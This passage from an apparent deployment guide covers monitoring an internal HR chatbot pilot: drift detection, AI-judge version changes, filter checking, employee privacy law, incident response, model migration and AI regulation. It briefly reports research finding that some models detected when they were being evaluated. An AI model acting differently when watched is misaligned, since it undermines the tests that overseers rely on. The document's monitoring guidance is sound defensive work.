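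Suppose the averages for three fragments were −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 and are now −0.6, −1.5 and −2.8. They changed by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2.

A permutation test shows whether 0.2 is unusually large. The software pools the earlier and later responses, then repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If nothing has changed, the random groups will often differ as much as the earlier and later responses did. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions give an S of 0.2 or more, p is 0.004.

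#### Accuracy and cost

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. The accuracy column gives the chance that a method scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
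| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. The saving is clear, but the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain because the margins of error for the top two methods overlap.

The researchers then checked 189 live connections from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when S was at least 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 connections and seven providers. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 connections, but one occurred on Microsoft's connection to GPT-4o.

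On average, that is 0.86 suspected changes per connection per year. The researchers had no independent record to check them against. Of the four providers they contacted, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those said it made changes regularly.

#### Why an alert needs a second test

The method shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. It cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. It can also flag changes that no employee would notice. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the fragments attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software represents text. If a provider made replies shorter without affecting the first fragment, the method would miss it.

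An alert is therefore a good reason to run the probe set early. Comparing the two checks can also help to find the cause. If the team sends "x" directly to the provider, the request bypasses the company's own instructions, documents and filter. If the probe set results get worse but the probabilities don't change, that suggests checking those three first.

Many services do not return log probabilities. Of the 710 connections that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers, only 164, or 23%, did. In September 2025, OpenAI also set a minimum output of 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

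For the remaining services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two fragments. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the model can cause a prompt that used to produce both openings to produce only one. To find such prompts, the software sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that receive more than one answer. For most of the commercial services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The paper reports tests on 131 connections and puts the method's cost at about a thirtieth of that of other text-only methods. Like log probabilities, the method cannot show whether the assistant has become ruder.

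### When the judge has changed

If an AI judge labels the replies, a change in the judge can look just like a change in the assistant. The judge is usually a hosted model too, and its provider may update it under the same name. Suppose the 500 replies are as good as they were two months ago, but the judge now counts curt wording as an insult. Failures could rise from 10 to 20, and the paired test would give p = 0.03.

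As with a changed filter, the team can check whether the judge caused the apparent drift by rescoring the 500 saved baseline replies. If the current judge fails 19 of them instead of 10, almost all of the apparent drift came from the judge. The fair comparison is then 19 failures against 20, because the same judge scored both the old and new replies.

Li's method applies this idea continuously. It keeps a set of examples with fixed human labels and has the current judge rescore some of them alongside live items. A change in the assistant cannot affect these examples, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. With 200 examples and one rescored after every five live items, the method detected the switch in all 60 trials on ratings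 of chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 examples and one rescored after every 20 live items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 trials on each task.

Updating a judge model can make its scoring stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, but a newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor. After an update, a small Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each, so someone who read only the explanations would have thought the judge was working.

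Zhang and Yang recommend spending about 200 calls on known examples before relying on a new judge. The results determine what to do:

- If the judge no longer separates good examples from bad ones, do not use it.
- If it ranks the examples in a different order, keep the old judge or rescore everything with the new one.
- If it is only stricter or more lenient overall, adjust the scores or the pass mark.

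The suggested cut-offs are provisional, and the Mistral judge that failed on proposals worked on code reviews. A pilot should therefore use examples from its own work, including many harmful ones.

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect drift, because mistakes it makes both before and after a change cancel out in the comparison. This is true only if the judge's mistakes do not depend on which version wrote the reply, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns against. For example, a new model might apologise more often, and a judge that treats apologies as a sign of good behaviour would miss some of its insults.

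Even an unchanged judge is slightly inconsistent. When Kaplan's labelling model scored the same 600 replies again, 1.5% of the labels changed. At that rate, seven or eight of the pilot's 500 labels would change on a second scoring, which is a lot when all the evidence for drift comes from 18 prompts. A person should read the old and new replies to those 18 prompts before anyone blames the provider. At 25 replies an hour, reading all 36 takes about an hour and a half.

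## Monitoring live use and responding to problems

The team needs evidence from real use as well as from weekly test runs, because a probe set contains only the questions that somebody thought to write down. Staff will ask other questions, paste in documents the team has never seen and argue with the assistant at length, and the tests won't cover any of this. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them.

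| Live signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of conversations | Harm that the filter misses, and failures nobody expected | Seldom catches anything rare, and intrudes on privacy |
| Flags per thousand messages | A sudden change in the assistant, the filter or its users | Does not show which of them changed |
| Refusals per thousand questions | A model or filter that has become stricter or more lenient | Some refusals are correct |
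| Reports from users | Harm that mattered to somebody | Many people will not bother, or will not dare |
| Topics of questions | New uses that nobody approved | Software has to analyse the text |

Some providers mark refusals in the data they return. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to check for a "refusal" stop reason and its category before using a reply. Counting these marks is more reliable than searching for apologetic phrases, although it would miss refusals written in ordinary prose.

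A report button beside every reply makes it easier for users to complain and lets them show the team which conversations they want somebody to read. Two similar reports from different people in one week deserve an investigation, even if neither would alone. Totals are usually enough for tracking topics. For example, a rise in questions about performance reviews from 2% to 12% of all questions would suggest that managers had found a new use for the tool.

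### Why reviewers must read messages that the filter passed

In the running example, reviewers who read all 278 of the month's flagged messages will not see the 20 harmful ones among the 9,722 that the filter passed. If the filter deteriorated and missed 60 harmful messages instead of 20, the reviewers would find 40 instead of 80 and might conclude that harmful messages had become less common.

Badagi and colleagues recommend that people regularly review a representative sample of all outputs, whatever their automated scores. But a small sample will seldom include rare misses. If reviewers read 200 of the passed messages, which takes about eight hours, they have a 34% chance of finding any of the 20 misses. If they find none, then by the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 146 messages.

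Reviewers can find more misses in the same eight hours if they read a larger share of the doubtful messages. Suppose 700 of the passed messages scored just below the filter's threshold. Reviewers could read one in five of those (140 messages) and one in 150 of the other 9,000 or so (60 messages). Each miss found near the threshold then counts as five, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 150. Two misses near the threshold and none elsewhere would give a rough estimate of ten misses for the month. The 60 other messages are still worth reading because a filter can score a toxic message well below the threshold.

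Sampling whole conversations is better for finding an assistant that deteriorates over many turns, but it exposes more of one person's writing.

### When the number of flags jumps

Suppose the pilot has grown to about 3,600 messages a week, of which the filter usually flags 100. One week it flags 140. If flags occur independently and at a steady average rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average:

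standard deviation = √100 = 10

(140 − 100) ÷ 10 = 4 standard deviations above normal.

On that assumption, a count of 140 or more would occur by chance in about one week in 11,000, so something has almost certainly changed.

In practice, flags are often not independent. An HR officer who summarises a long harassment complaint may set off a dozen in an afternoon. If flags arrive in groups of four, the standard deviation doubles to 20, and chance alone would produce a week like this about once in 30. Counting flagged conversations instead of individual flags removes much of this problem. The team can also look at how much its weekly counts have varied.

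| Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|
| Staff sent more messages | Calculate the rate. With 5,000 messages, 140 flags are still 28 per thousand, the usual figure |
| One person or one case caused the rise | Count the users and conversations behind the flags, without names |
| Staff have a new use for the assistant | Compare topics and teams with earlier weeks |
| Somebody changed the filter | Run the saved, labelled replies through it again |
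| The model or its instructions changed | Run the probe set |
| Somebody added documents | See which files the flagged replies drew on |
| Staff are provoking the assistant | Compare flags on questions with flags on replies, then read some of them |

Calculating the rate and counting the users takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. If flags on replies have risen but flags on questions have not, the cause is more likely to be the assistant or its documents than the staff.

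A fall from 100 weekly flags to 60 is as unusual as a rise to 140, and it may be more dangerous. The filter may have stopped checking some messages, somebody may have raised a threshold, or staff may have taken their awkward questions to personal accounts. A partial failure is easy to overlook, because a filter that is down for one working day in five would cut the count only from 100 to 80, a fall of two standard deviations. The log of completed checks would show the gap. Software can also send the filter a known harmful message every hour and alert the team if the filter lets it through, as long as these test messages are left out of the weekly totals.

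### What employee privacy allows

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Data protection and monitoring workers* that an employer may monitor staff if it has a clear purpose and a lawful basis, and chooses the least intrusive means. Consent will rarely provide that basis, because few employees feel free to refuse. The ICO describes "legitimate interests" as the most flexible alternative. To rely on it, the employer must identify a genuine interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it and weigh it against the interests of staff. Conversations with an HR assistant are likely to mention health, union membership or sexual orientation, and the employer needs a further legal condition to process those details.

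The regulator's advice on monitoring emails and workplace chat is the closest match for monitoring an assistant's logs. ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, before an employer monitors messages. Reading the content of messages is hard to justify if traffic records would serve the purpose, and the employer must first have a clear policy on when content may be read. The ICO has marked this page as under review because of a 2025 change in the law, so a deployer should check for a newer version.

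A pilot team can apply the same principle by starting with numbers and reading text only when they are not enough:

- The whole team sees weekly totals of flags, refusals, errors and topics.
- Trained reviewers read the conversations that users report, and flagged messages without names.
- The same reviewers read a random sample of a fixed size, also without names.
- Reviewers identify an employee only for a reason listed in the policy, such as a threat, and with the approval of a named person who does not manage that employee.

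Removing names gives limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can reveal who a user is. In a pilot of 500 people, a phrase like "my manager at the Leeds warehouse" may be enough to identify the user.

Staff need to know all this before monitoring begins, including how long the company keeps the logs. The European Ombudsman's data protection record for its own trial of an assistant is a useful model. It lists users' names and roles, security and billing logs, prompts and replies, and the checks for abusive use. It also covers people who never used the assistant but whose details appear in the documents. The provider may keep copies too. Spain's data protection authority, AEPD (2026), advises organisations to check before signing a contract how the provider handles logs and whether it trains on the data.

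The ICO warns against "function creep", in which an employer gradually uses information for wider purposes than it first intended. A company that keeps logs to check the assistant's safety should not later use them to compare employees' productivity. But it may have a duty to act on harassment that its reviewers discover, so the notice should explain what reviewers must report.

Germany also gives employees a collective right. The law firm Covington's guide *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains that an employer must reach agreement with its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing AI that can monitor them. Without an agreement, the council can ask a court to stop the launch or suspend a system already in use. An assistant with individual accounts and a log probably counts as AI that can monitor staff, even if the employer doesn't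 intend to monitor anyone.

The Hamburg Labour Court decided differently in January 2024 about ChatGPT accounts that employees had created themselves. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* explains that the employer had no access to those accounts and could not know who used them, when or for what. That reasoning would not help a company that logs every conversation. Covington expects reforms intended to help employers introduce AI more easily and quickly, so a deployer should record the date of its legal advice.

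Even lawful monitoring can distort the evidence it is meant to collect. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO publishes new guidance on monitoring employees* reports a survey in which 70% of the public said they would find any monitoring by an employer intrusive. The survey measured attitudes and did not ask about AI assistants, so it doesn't show how much people would change what they type. But an employee who thinks HR reads every chat is unlikely to ask the company's assistant how to report her manager. The sample would contain mostly questions people are happy for their employer to see, and the pilot would look safer than it is.

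The ICO recommends consulting staff or their representatives while the employer can still change its monitoring plans. Publishing the size of the sample may also reassure staff, since "Two reviewers read 200 messages a month, without names" is less alarming than "we may monitor your use".

### Checking the filter without reading the conversations

If nobody is allowed to read the conversations, a second model could check the filter's decisions. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this idea at Microsoft in *CorrectGuard*. Their model receives a text and the filter's decision, then judges whether the decision is correct. It learns from public labelled examples, so nobody has to label the company's own messages.

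The researchers took up to 6,000 items from each of 13 public datasets, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary questions. They ran three open filters on every item and recorded which decisions were right. They then tested the checker on each dataset in turn, using examples drawn only from the other 12. This imitates a live service, where the messages also differ from the examples.

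The most accurate checkers were versions of GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt. The table gives averages across the 13 datasets for the most accurate version of each filter.

| Filter | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Filter's decisions that were right | Checker's verdicts that were right | Filter's mistakes that the checker found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% | 58% | 84% | 72% |
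| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% | 68% | 79% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 6% | 49% | 69% | 83% | 62% |

Granite Guardian's decisions were right 58% of the time, so using the checker improved on trusting them all by about 26 percentage points. The improvement was 11 points for Qwen3Guard and 14 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Some of this gain may come from using a stronger model as the checker. A filter has only two possible answers, so judging whether its answer is right amounts to classifying the text again.

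The checker helped on only some datasets. With Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions did better than trusting the filter alone on 11 of the 13 datasets. The exceptions were OpenOrca, a set of ordinary, harmless requests, and a collection of attacks sent by email. With Qwen3Guard, the three versions did better on only six to eight datasets. The failure on OpenOrca matters most for a pilot because its requests are the most like office work.

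A filter is right far more often in an office than on these datasets, so a checker has fewer mistakes to correct. The averages for gpt-oss-safeguard imply that the checker wrongly doubted roughly a tenth of the correct decisions. In the running example, the filter makes 218 mistakes and 9,782 correct decisions a month. A checker with the same error rates would find about 135 of the mistakes and doubt about 980 correct decisions, so only 12% of the decisions it doubted would be mistakes.

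The checkers' confidence was also unreliable. GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities, and among the smaller models that did, even the best calibrated had an average gap of about 20 points between confidence and accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank a filter's decisions, not to estimate its overall accuracy. With the best checkers, a team could accept the highest-ranked 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of no more than 10%, and send the rest to a stronger automated check.

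Some privacy rules forbid even a second model from reading the text. For those cases, the researchers removed personal details, turned each text into a string of 3,072 ones and zeros and added random noise. These strings lost so much information that, at the same 10% error rate, the checker could accept fewer than 2% of the decisions by Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard.

A pilot could use the ranking to choose which 200 messages people read, while still picking some at random. It should not report a miss rate based on the scores. Data protection law still applies, because software that analyses an employee's conversation processes personal data.

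### Responding to a report

One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that it was unclear what to do when monitoring detected an anomaly. A pilot team should decide this before launch.

Every report, whether from a user, a filter or the probe set, should go to one named person, with a deputy for absences. Staff also need a contact outside the pilot team, since an employee may not want to describe a sexual remark to the colleague who built the assistant.

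A reply's grade under the content policy is based on its text, but the severity of an incident also depends on who saw the reply, whether anybody acted on it and whether the fault is continuing.

| Severity | Example | Respond within | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A mildly rude reply that only the user saw | A week | Record it and look for similar reports |
| Serious | An insult in a summary that several people read, or the same fault in several reports | The same working day | Switch off the affected use or document collection |
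| Critical | A threat, sexual content about a real person, leaked health details, or abuse sent outside the company | Minutes | Switch off the whole assistant |

At least two people on duty should be able to switch the assistant off without asking anyone. Switching it on again should require the agreement of whoever approved the pilot. An unnecessary shutdown inconveniences 500 people for an afternoon, whereas a delay can let harm continue, as when Grok ran for 16 hours with the instructions that had made it abusive. Separate switches for each tool, document collection and user group let the team disable only the affected part, so other people can keep working.

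Before changing anything, the team should save the complete input behind the bad reply and the settings at the time, or it may never find the cause. To return to the earlier version, it then has to restore the model, system prompt, filter settings and documents together. The team should practise this before launch and time it. If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, there may be no earlier version to restore. In that case, the team has to make the filtering stricter, switch to another model that has passed the tests, or turn the assistant off.

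Toxic output may harm someone other than the user. If colleagues have read an insulting summary, somebody should tell its target what happened and who saw it, apologise, and offer an HR contact who does not work on the pilot. If only the user saw the insult, telling the target could do more harm than good, so HR should decide whether to tell them. The company should keep one copy securely as evidence, correct or delete the others, and have a person reconsider any decision that relied on the text. If personal information leaked, the data protection officer needs to know the same day because legal deadlines can be short. If an employee deliberately asked for the abuse, the ordinary conduct procedure applies, separately from these steps.

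#### What to record

For any output, Badagi and colleagues recommend being able to retrieve:

- the model version and its settings
- the version of the prompt, with anything that the software inserted
- the retrieved documents and their sources
- the latest test results for that prompt.

An incident record should also state who reported the problem and when, who saw the reply, what the team switched off, who made each decision and what help the company gave. The record will contain some of the worst text in the pilot, so only a few people should have access to it, and it should have a deletion date.

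Badagi and colleagues also recommend turning each incident into a test before deploying the fix. Suppose a summary calls a complainant "hysterical", a word that appears nowhere in the documents. The team changes the identifying details, adds the case to its tests and confirms that the faulty assistant fails, then applies the fix and reruns the test. If the faulty version passes, the test has not reproduced the problem, and a pass after the fix would not show that the fix worked. The team should run the case at least 20 times on each version. It should also ask why the existing tests missed the fault, since they may lack a whole kind of prompt.

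### Changing the model on purpose

According to Badagi and colleagues, providers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release, so a long pilot may have to change models partway through. Many teams improve the system prompt at the same time. Badagi and colleagues consider changing both at once the riskiest kind of change, because teams often test only the final combination. An invented example with the 500-prompt probe set shows the problem.

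| Version | Failures |
|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | 10 |
| New model, old prompt | 4 |
| New model, new prompt | 11 |

The new model was better, but the new prompt almost tripled its failures. A team that compared only the 10 and the 11 would conclude that little had changed.

Prompts written for one model can work less well on the next, a problem that *Prompt Migration* (2025) calls "prompt migration". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* recommends running existing prompts unchanged to establish a baseline, then changing one thing at a time. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* also begins by replacing only the model's name. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that the company's prompting guide for GPT-5.5 tells developers to start again with the smallest prompt that works. A team can follow both pieces of advice by testing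 the new model with the old prompt first, then treating the rewritten prompt as a separate change.

The full procedure has eight steps:

1. **Look for changes that cause no error.** Claude Opus 5.5 uses medium reasoning effort by default, while Claude Fable 5.2 uses high. According to Anthropic, a request that does not specify the effort will still succeed, and only the cost, speed and results will differ. The team should set such options explicitly.
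2. **Check the privacy notice.** Claude Fable 5.2 normally requires Anthropic to keep data for 30 days, but some customers can use Opus 5.5 under an older arrangement with no retention. A company that has told staff that the provider keeps nothing would have to correct its notice before switching.
3. **Check that the monitoring still works.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and log-probability settings whenever a model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra always does. A team that tracks log probabilities to detect drift would lose that check.
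4. **Run the probe set on the new model with the old prompt, documents and filter.** Compare the results with the approved baseline prompt by prompt, and have people check the AI judge on some of the new replies.
5. **Retest the filter on the new replies.** A different writing style can change the number of false alarms even if the replies are no more toxic.
6. **Revise the prompt if necessary, then test again.** OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, so the team should look for conflicting ones.
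7. **Test any substitute model.** Anthropic lets developers send requests that Fable 5.2 declines to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Staff could then receive answers to the most sensitive questions from a model that nobody at the company has tested.
8. **Switch a small group first, and keep the old version ready.** In the running example, 25 of the 500 staff would receive about 115 replies in two weeks. If all of them were acceptable, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.6%, so this trial will catch only common problems. If it goes well, the team can move everyone else and save a new baseline.

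## What regulators and standards expect of a deployer

A company that has a content policy, tests its assistant and records incidents already has much of what a regulator would ask to see. Whether the law requires any of this depends on where the company operates and what it uses the assistant for. The European Union's AI Act is law. The other main texts are two NIST publications, a voluntary international standard, guidance from the US banking agencies, guidelines from Singapore's central bank and a handbook by Singapore's banks. Harassment and data protection law apply to a pilot in any case.

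### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI in their work, and organisations elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Article 2 exempts testing before a system goes into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A pilot in which staff do real work therefore falls under the Act, however few people take part.

A company can be both a deployer and a provider. Under the Act, a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even if only for their own use. The company in the 500-person example connects its own software to a hosted model, so it may count as the provider of the assistant, though not of the model. A company that buys a finished product is usually only a deployer.

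Two rules have applied to every deployer since 2 February 2025. Article 4 requires deployers to take measures to give staff who work with AI a sufficient understanding of it, which in a pilot mostly means training. Article 5 bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a voice, a face or a typing rhythm. The ban would therefore cover software that judges an employee's mood from her voice, but not a filter that labels written text as angry.

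Most of the Act's deployer duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the list of these includes several employment uses.

| What the assistant does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about leave | Not high-risk |
| Summarises a grievance for the investigating manager | Uncertain |
| Filters or ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Rates employees' performance or behaviour | High-risk |

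The second row is uncertain because the Act makes an exception for systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work and do not materially influence a decision. A neutral summary might qualify if the manager also reads the original documents, but one that ends "the complaint appears unfounded" probably would not. The exception never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating people's personal characteristics, such as how well they work.

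Monitoring can create the same problem. If the company used toxicity scores to rate individual employees' behavior, the filter could become a high-risk system even though the assistant was not one.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
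- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

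None of these duties refers to toxic language, and an insult in a leaving card would not normally trigger them. A discriminatory summary that led to a dismissal might count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deployer must report serious incidents immediately.

Staff can also change the company's legal position by using the tool for a new purpose. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment. If recruiters in the pilot begin pasting in CVs and asking for the five best candidates, the company could face those duties for a tool it approved for questions about leave. The acceptable-use rules should forbid such uses by name, and the team can use the topic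 counts described earlier to notice them.

Under the 2024 text of the Act, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for employment uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and replacing the general training duty with a task for governments. The date for a particular pilot depends on the amended text, so the company's lawyers should confirm it in the EU's Official Journal. A breach of the Article 26 duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

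### Two voluntary frameworks

NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, is voluntary. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions for organisations that develop or use generative AI, including those running internal pilots. It places hateful, threatening and stereotyping text under "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". A separate category for obscene, degrading and abusive content mainly concerns images.

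The Profile suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them in "go/no-go" decisions about deployment, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. It also suggests preparing a way to deactivate the system and updating incident plans as people find new uses for it.

The Profile also recommends assessing the wellbeing of people whose work on a system exposes them to offensive or violent material, which in a pilot means the reviewers. A reviewer who reads flagged messages for eight hours a month needs less support than a full-time content moderator, but should still be able to hand over a case that is distressing or concerns someone they know.

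Voluntary guidance can have legal effect. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovered its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the Profile. The law has little to do with insults at work, but it gives American companies a reason to record which of the suggested actions they followed.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that supply it. Adoption is voluntary, but a customer can require it by contract. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation conforms.

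The standard's annex contains 38 controls, including assessing a system's effects on people, testing it, monitoring it in operation, recording events and giving staff a way to raise concerns. The organisation must state which controls it has left out and why. It also decides what to measure, how and when, so two certified companies could tolerate very different rates of toxic replies.

A certificate for an AI management system is weak evidence about any particular assistant. The organisation chooses which of its activities the system covers, and a new pilot may not be among them. A provider's certificate shows that an auditor examined how the company manages AI, but not how often its filter misses toxic output. An approver should ask for the certificate's scope statement, then for the filter's error rates.

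### What monitoring experts have not settled

NIST's other publication, AI 800-4 (March 2026), describes the difficulties of monitoring and sets no requirements. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended its three workshops in April and May 2025. AI 800-4 sorts their comments and the 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring. The last column of the table applies each kind to the 500-person pilot.

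| Kind of monitoring | Question it answers | Example in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The weekly probe set |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Filter outages and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Reports from users |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents |
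| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Who has read the logs, and when the company deletes them |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether one group of staff gets most of the false alarms |

If a pilot team monitors only toxicity, much of this table will be empty. That may be reasonable for an assistant that answers questions about employee leave, as long as the approver knows which rows are empty.

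Under functionality, Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning it has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Rao and colleagues list drift detection as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle to good monitoring. One participant asked how to detect when a model becomes stale.

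Both problems are harder to solve without reliable labels. After launch, correct labels for live messages are often late, expensive or unavailable, so a team may have nothing dependable to compare the assistant's answers with. This is a good reason to protect reviewers' labelling hours, which are easy to cut when a pilot runs over budget.

Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers judge a pilot team by its number of flagged replies, the team can improve that number fastest by raising the filter's threshold. Pop-up surveys are biased because the people who answer them tend to be unhappy.

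NIST's report records what practitioners found difficult in spring 2025 and does not test any methods. Later research has narrowed the problem of drift. Kaplan, for example, showed how to measure the smallest change that a probe set can detect. But a company that knows its probe set can detect a rise of 2.4 points must still decide whether that rise is acceptable. NIST's report also does not set a standard that a product could meet, so an approver should ask what a vendor means by "NIST-compliant monitoring".

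### Guidance for American banks

American banks had long managed the risks of their statistical models using guidance from 2011, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from it because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

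A bank's pilot assistant is therefore outside the guidance, but the guidance might cover its filter. The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A trained classifier that gives each message a toxicity score seems to fit that definition. A guard model built on a generative language model probably falls under the exclusion, even if it does the same job.

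The consequences are small in either case because the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets and to models that support significant business lines, which an internal pilot seldom does.

A bank could still borrow the guidance's main practices: testing during development, validation, monitoring, clear responsibilities and checks on outside suppliers' products. These suit an assistant well enough, except that validation in banking often means comparing a forecast with what later happened. No later event shows whether a summary was demeaning, so reviewers have to judge that against the content policy.

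In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" covering banks' use of generative AI and agents. The request would invite comments but create no duties, so a bank that waited for it before setting its own limits would still have no rule to follow.

### Singapore's guidelines and handbook

Singapore has taken nearly the opposite approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, as Digital Policy Alert confirms. They therefore cover a bank's internal pilot but not a manufacturer's.

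The guidelines take effect in two phases, as Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports.

| Date | Sections | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight, and systems for managing AI risk |
| 7 October 2028 | 5 and 6 | Controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the skills and capacity to use AI |

Most testing and monitoring of an assistant falls under life-cycle controls, so those expectations take effect last. A pilot that starts now will probably finish before either date. But if the bank hopes to expand the pilot, the assistant will have to meet both sets of expectations within two years, and any test records not kept during the pilot will be hard to reconstruct.

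The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects a financial institution's board and senior managers to oversee AI risks, with clear accountability and a stated risk appetite (how much risk the institution is willing to accept). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) adds that institutions should identify, assess and manage risks throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that they also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop, operate or provide. For example, a bank would still be accountable for an abusive reply that followed a provider's update to the model.

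Breaking MAS guidelines is neither a crime nor grounds for a civil penalty, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. That gives them more force than the American guidance. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, so the guidelines may expand.

The handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore has no such force. It is dated May 2025 but was released on 24 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Ten banks, MAS and the consultancy Accenture worked on it, drawing on more than 30 uses of generative AI in the banks. These include searching company knowledge and summarising documents, both ordinary tasks for an internal assistant.

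The banks identified 14 common risks and left four to other committees because these concerned subjects such as cybersecurity and outside suppliers. The remaining ten include "Toxic & Offensive Output". The handbook's suggested defences include content filters, careful prompts, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and monitoring.

The handbook's list of ten also includes "Model Degradation from Unexpected Use", a name that links worse performance to a change in how people use a system. The list has no equivalent entry for a provider changing the model, so a bank that worked only from the list could monitor how its staff use the system and still miss a model update.

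The Association of Banks in Singapore also considers it a risk when people affected by harmful output cannot give feedback or seek a remedy. In a pilot, these people include a colleague who is insulted in a summary but may never have used the assistant. A report button in the chat window would not help her, so the company needs a contact that anyone can use.

Four days before the handbook, MAS published a toolkit with practical guidance and case studies from financial institutions. Rajah & Tann explain that its structure follows the draft guidelines, which were then still under review. A bank that built its procedures on the toolkit should compare them with the final guidelines.

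### Which expectations recur, and which numbers exist

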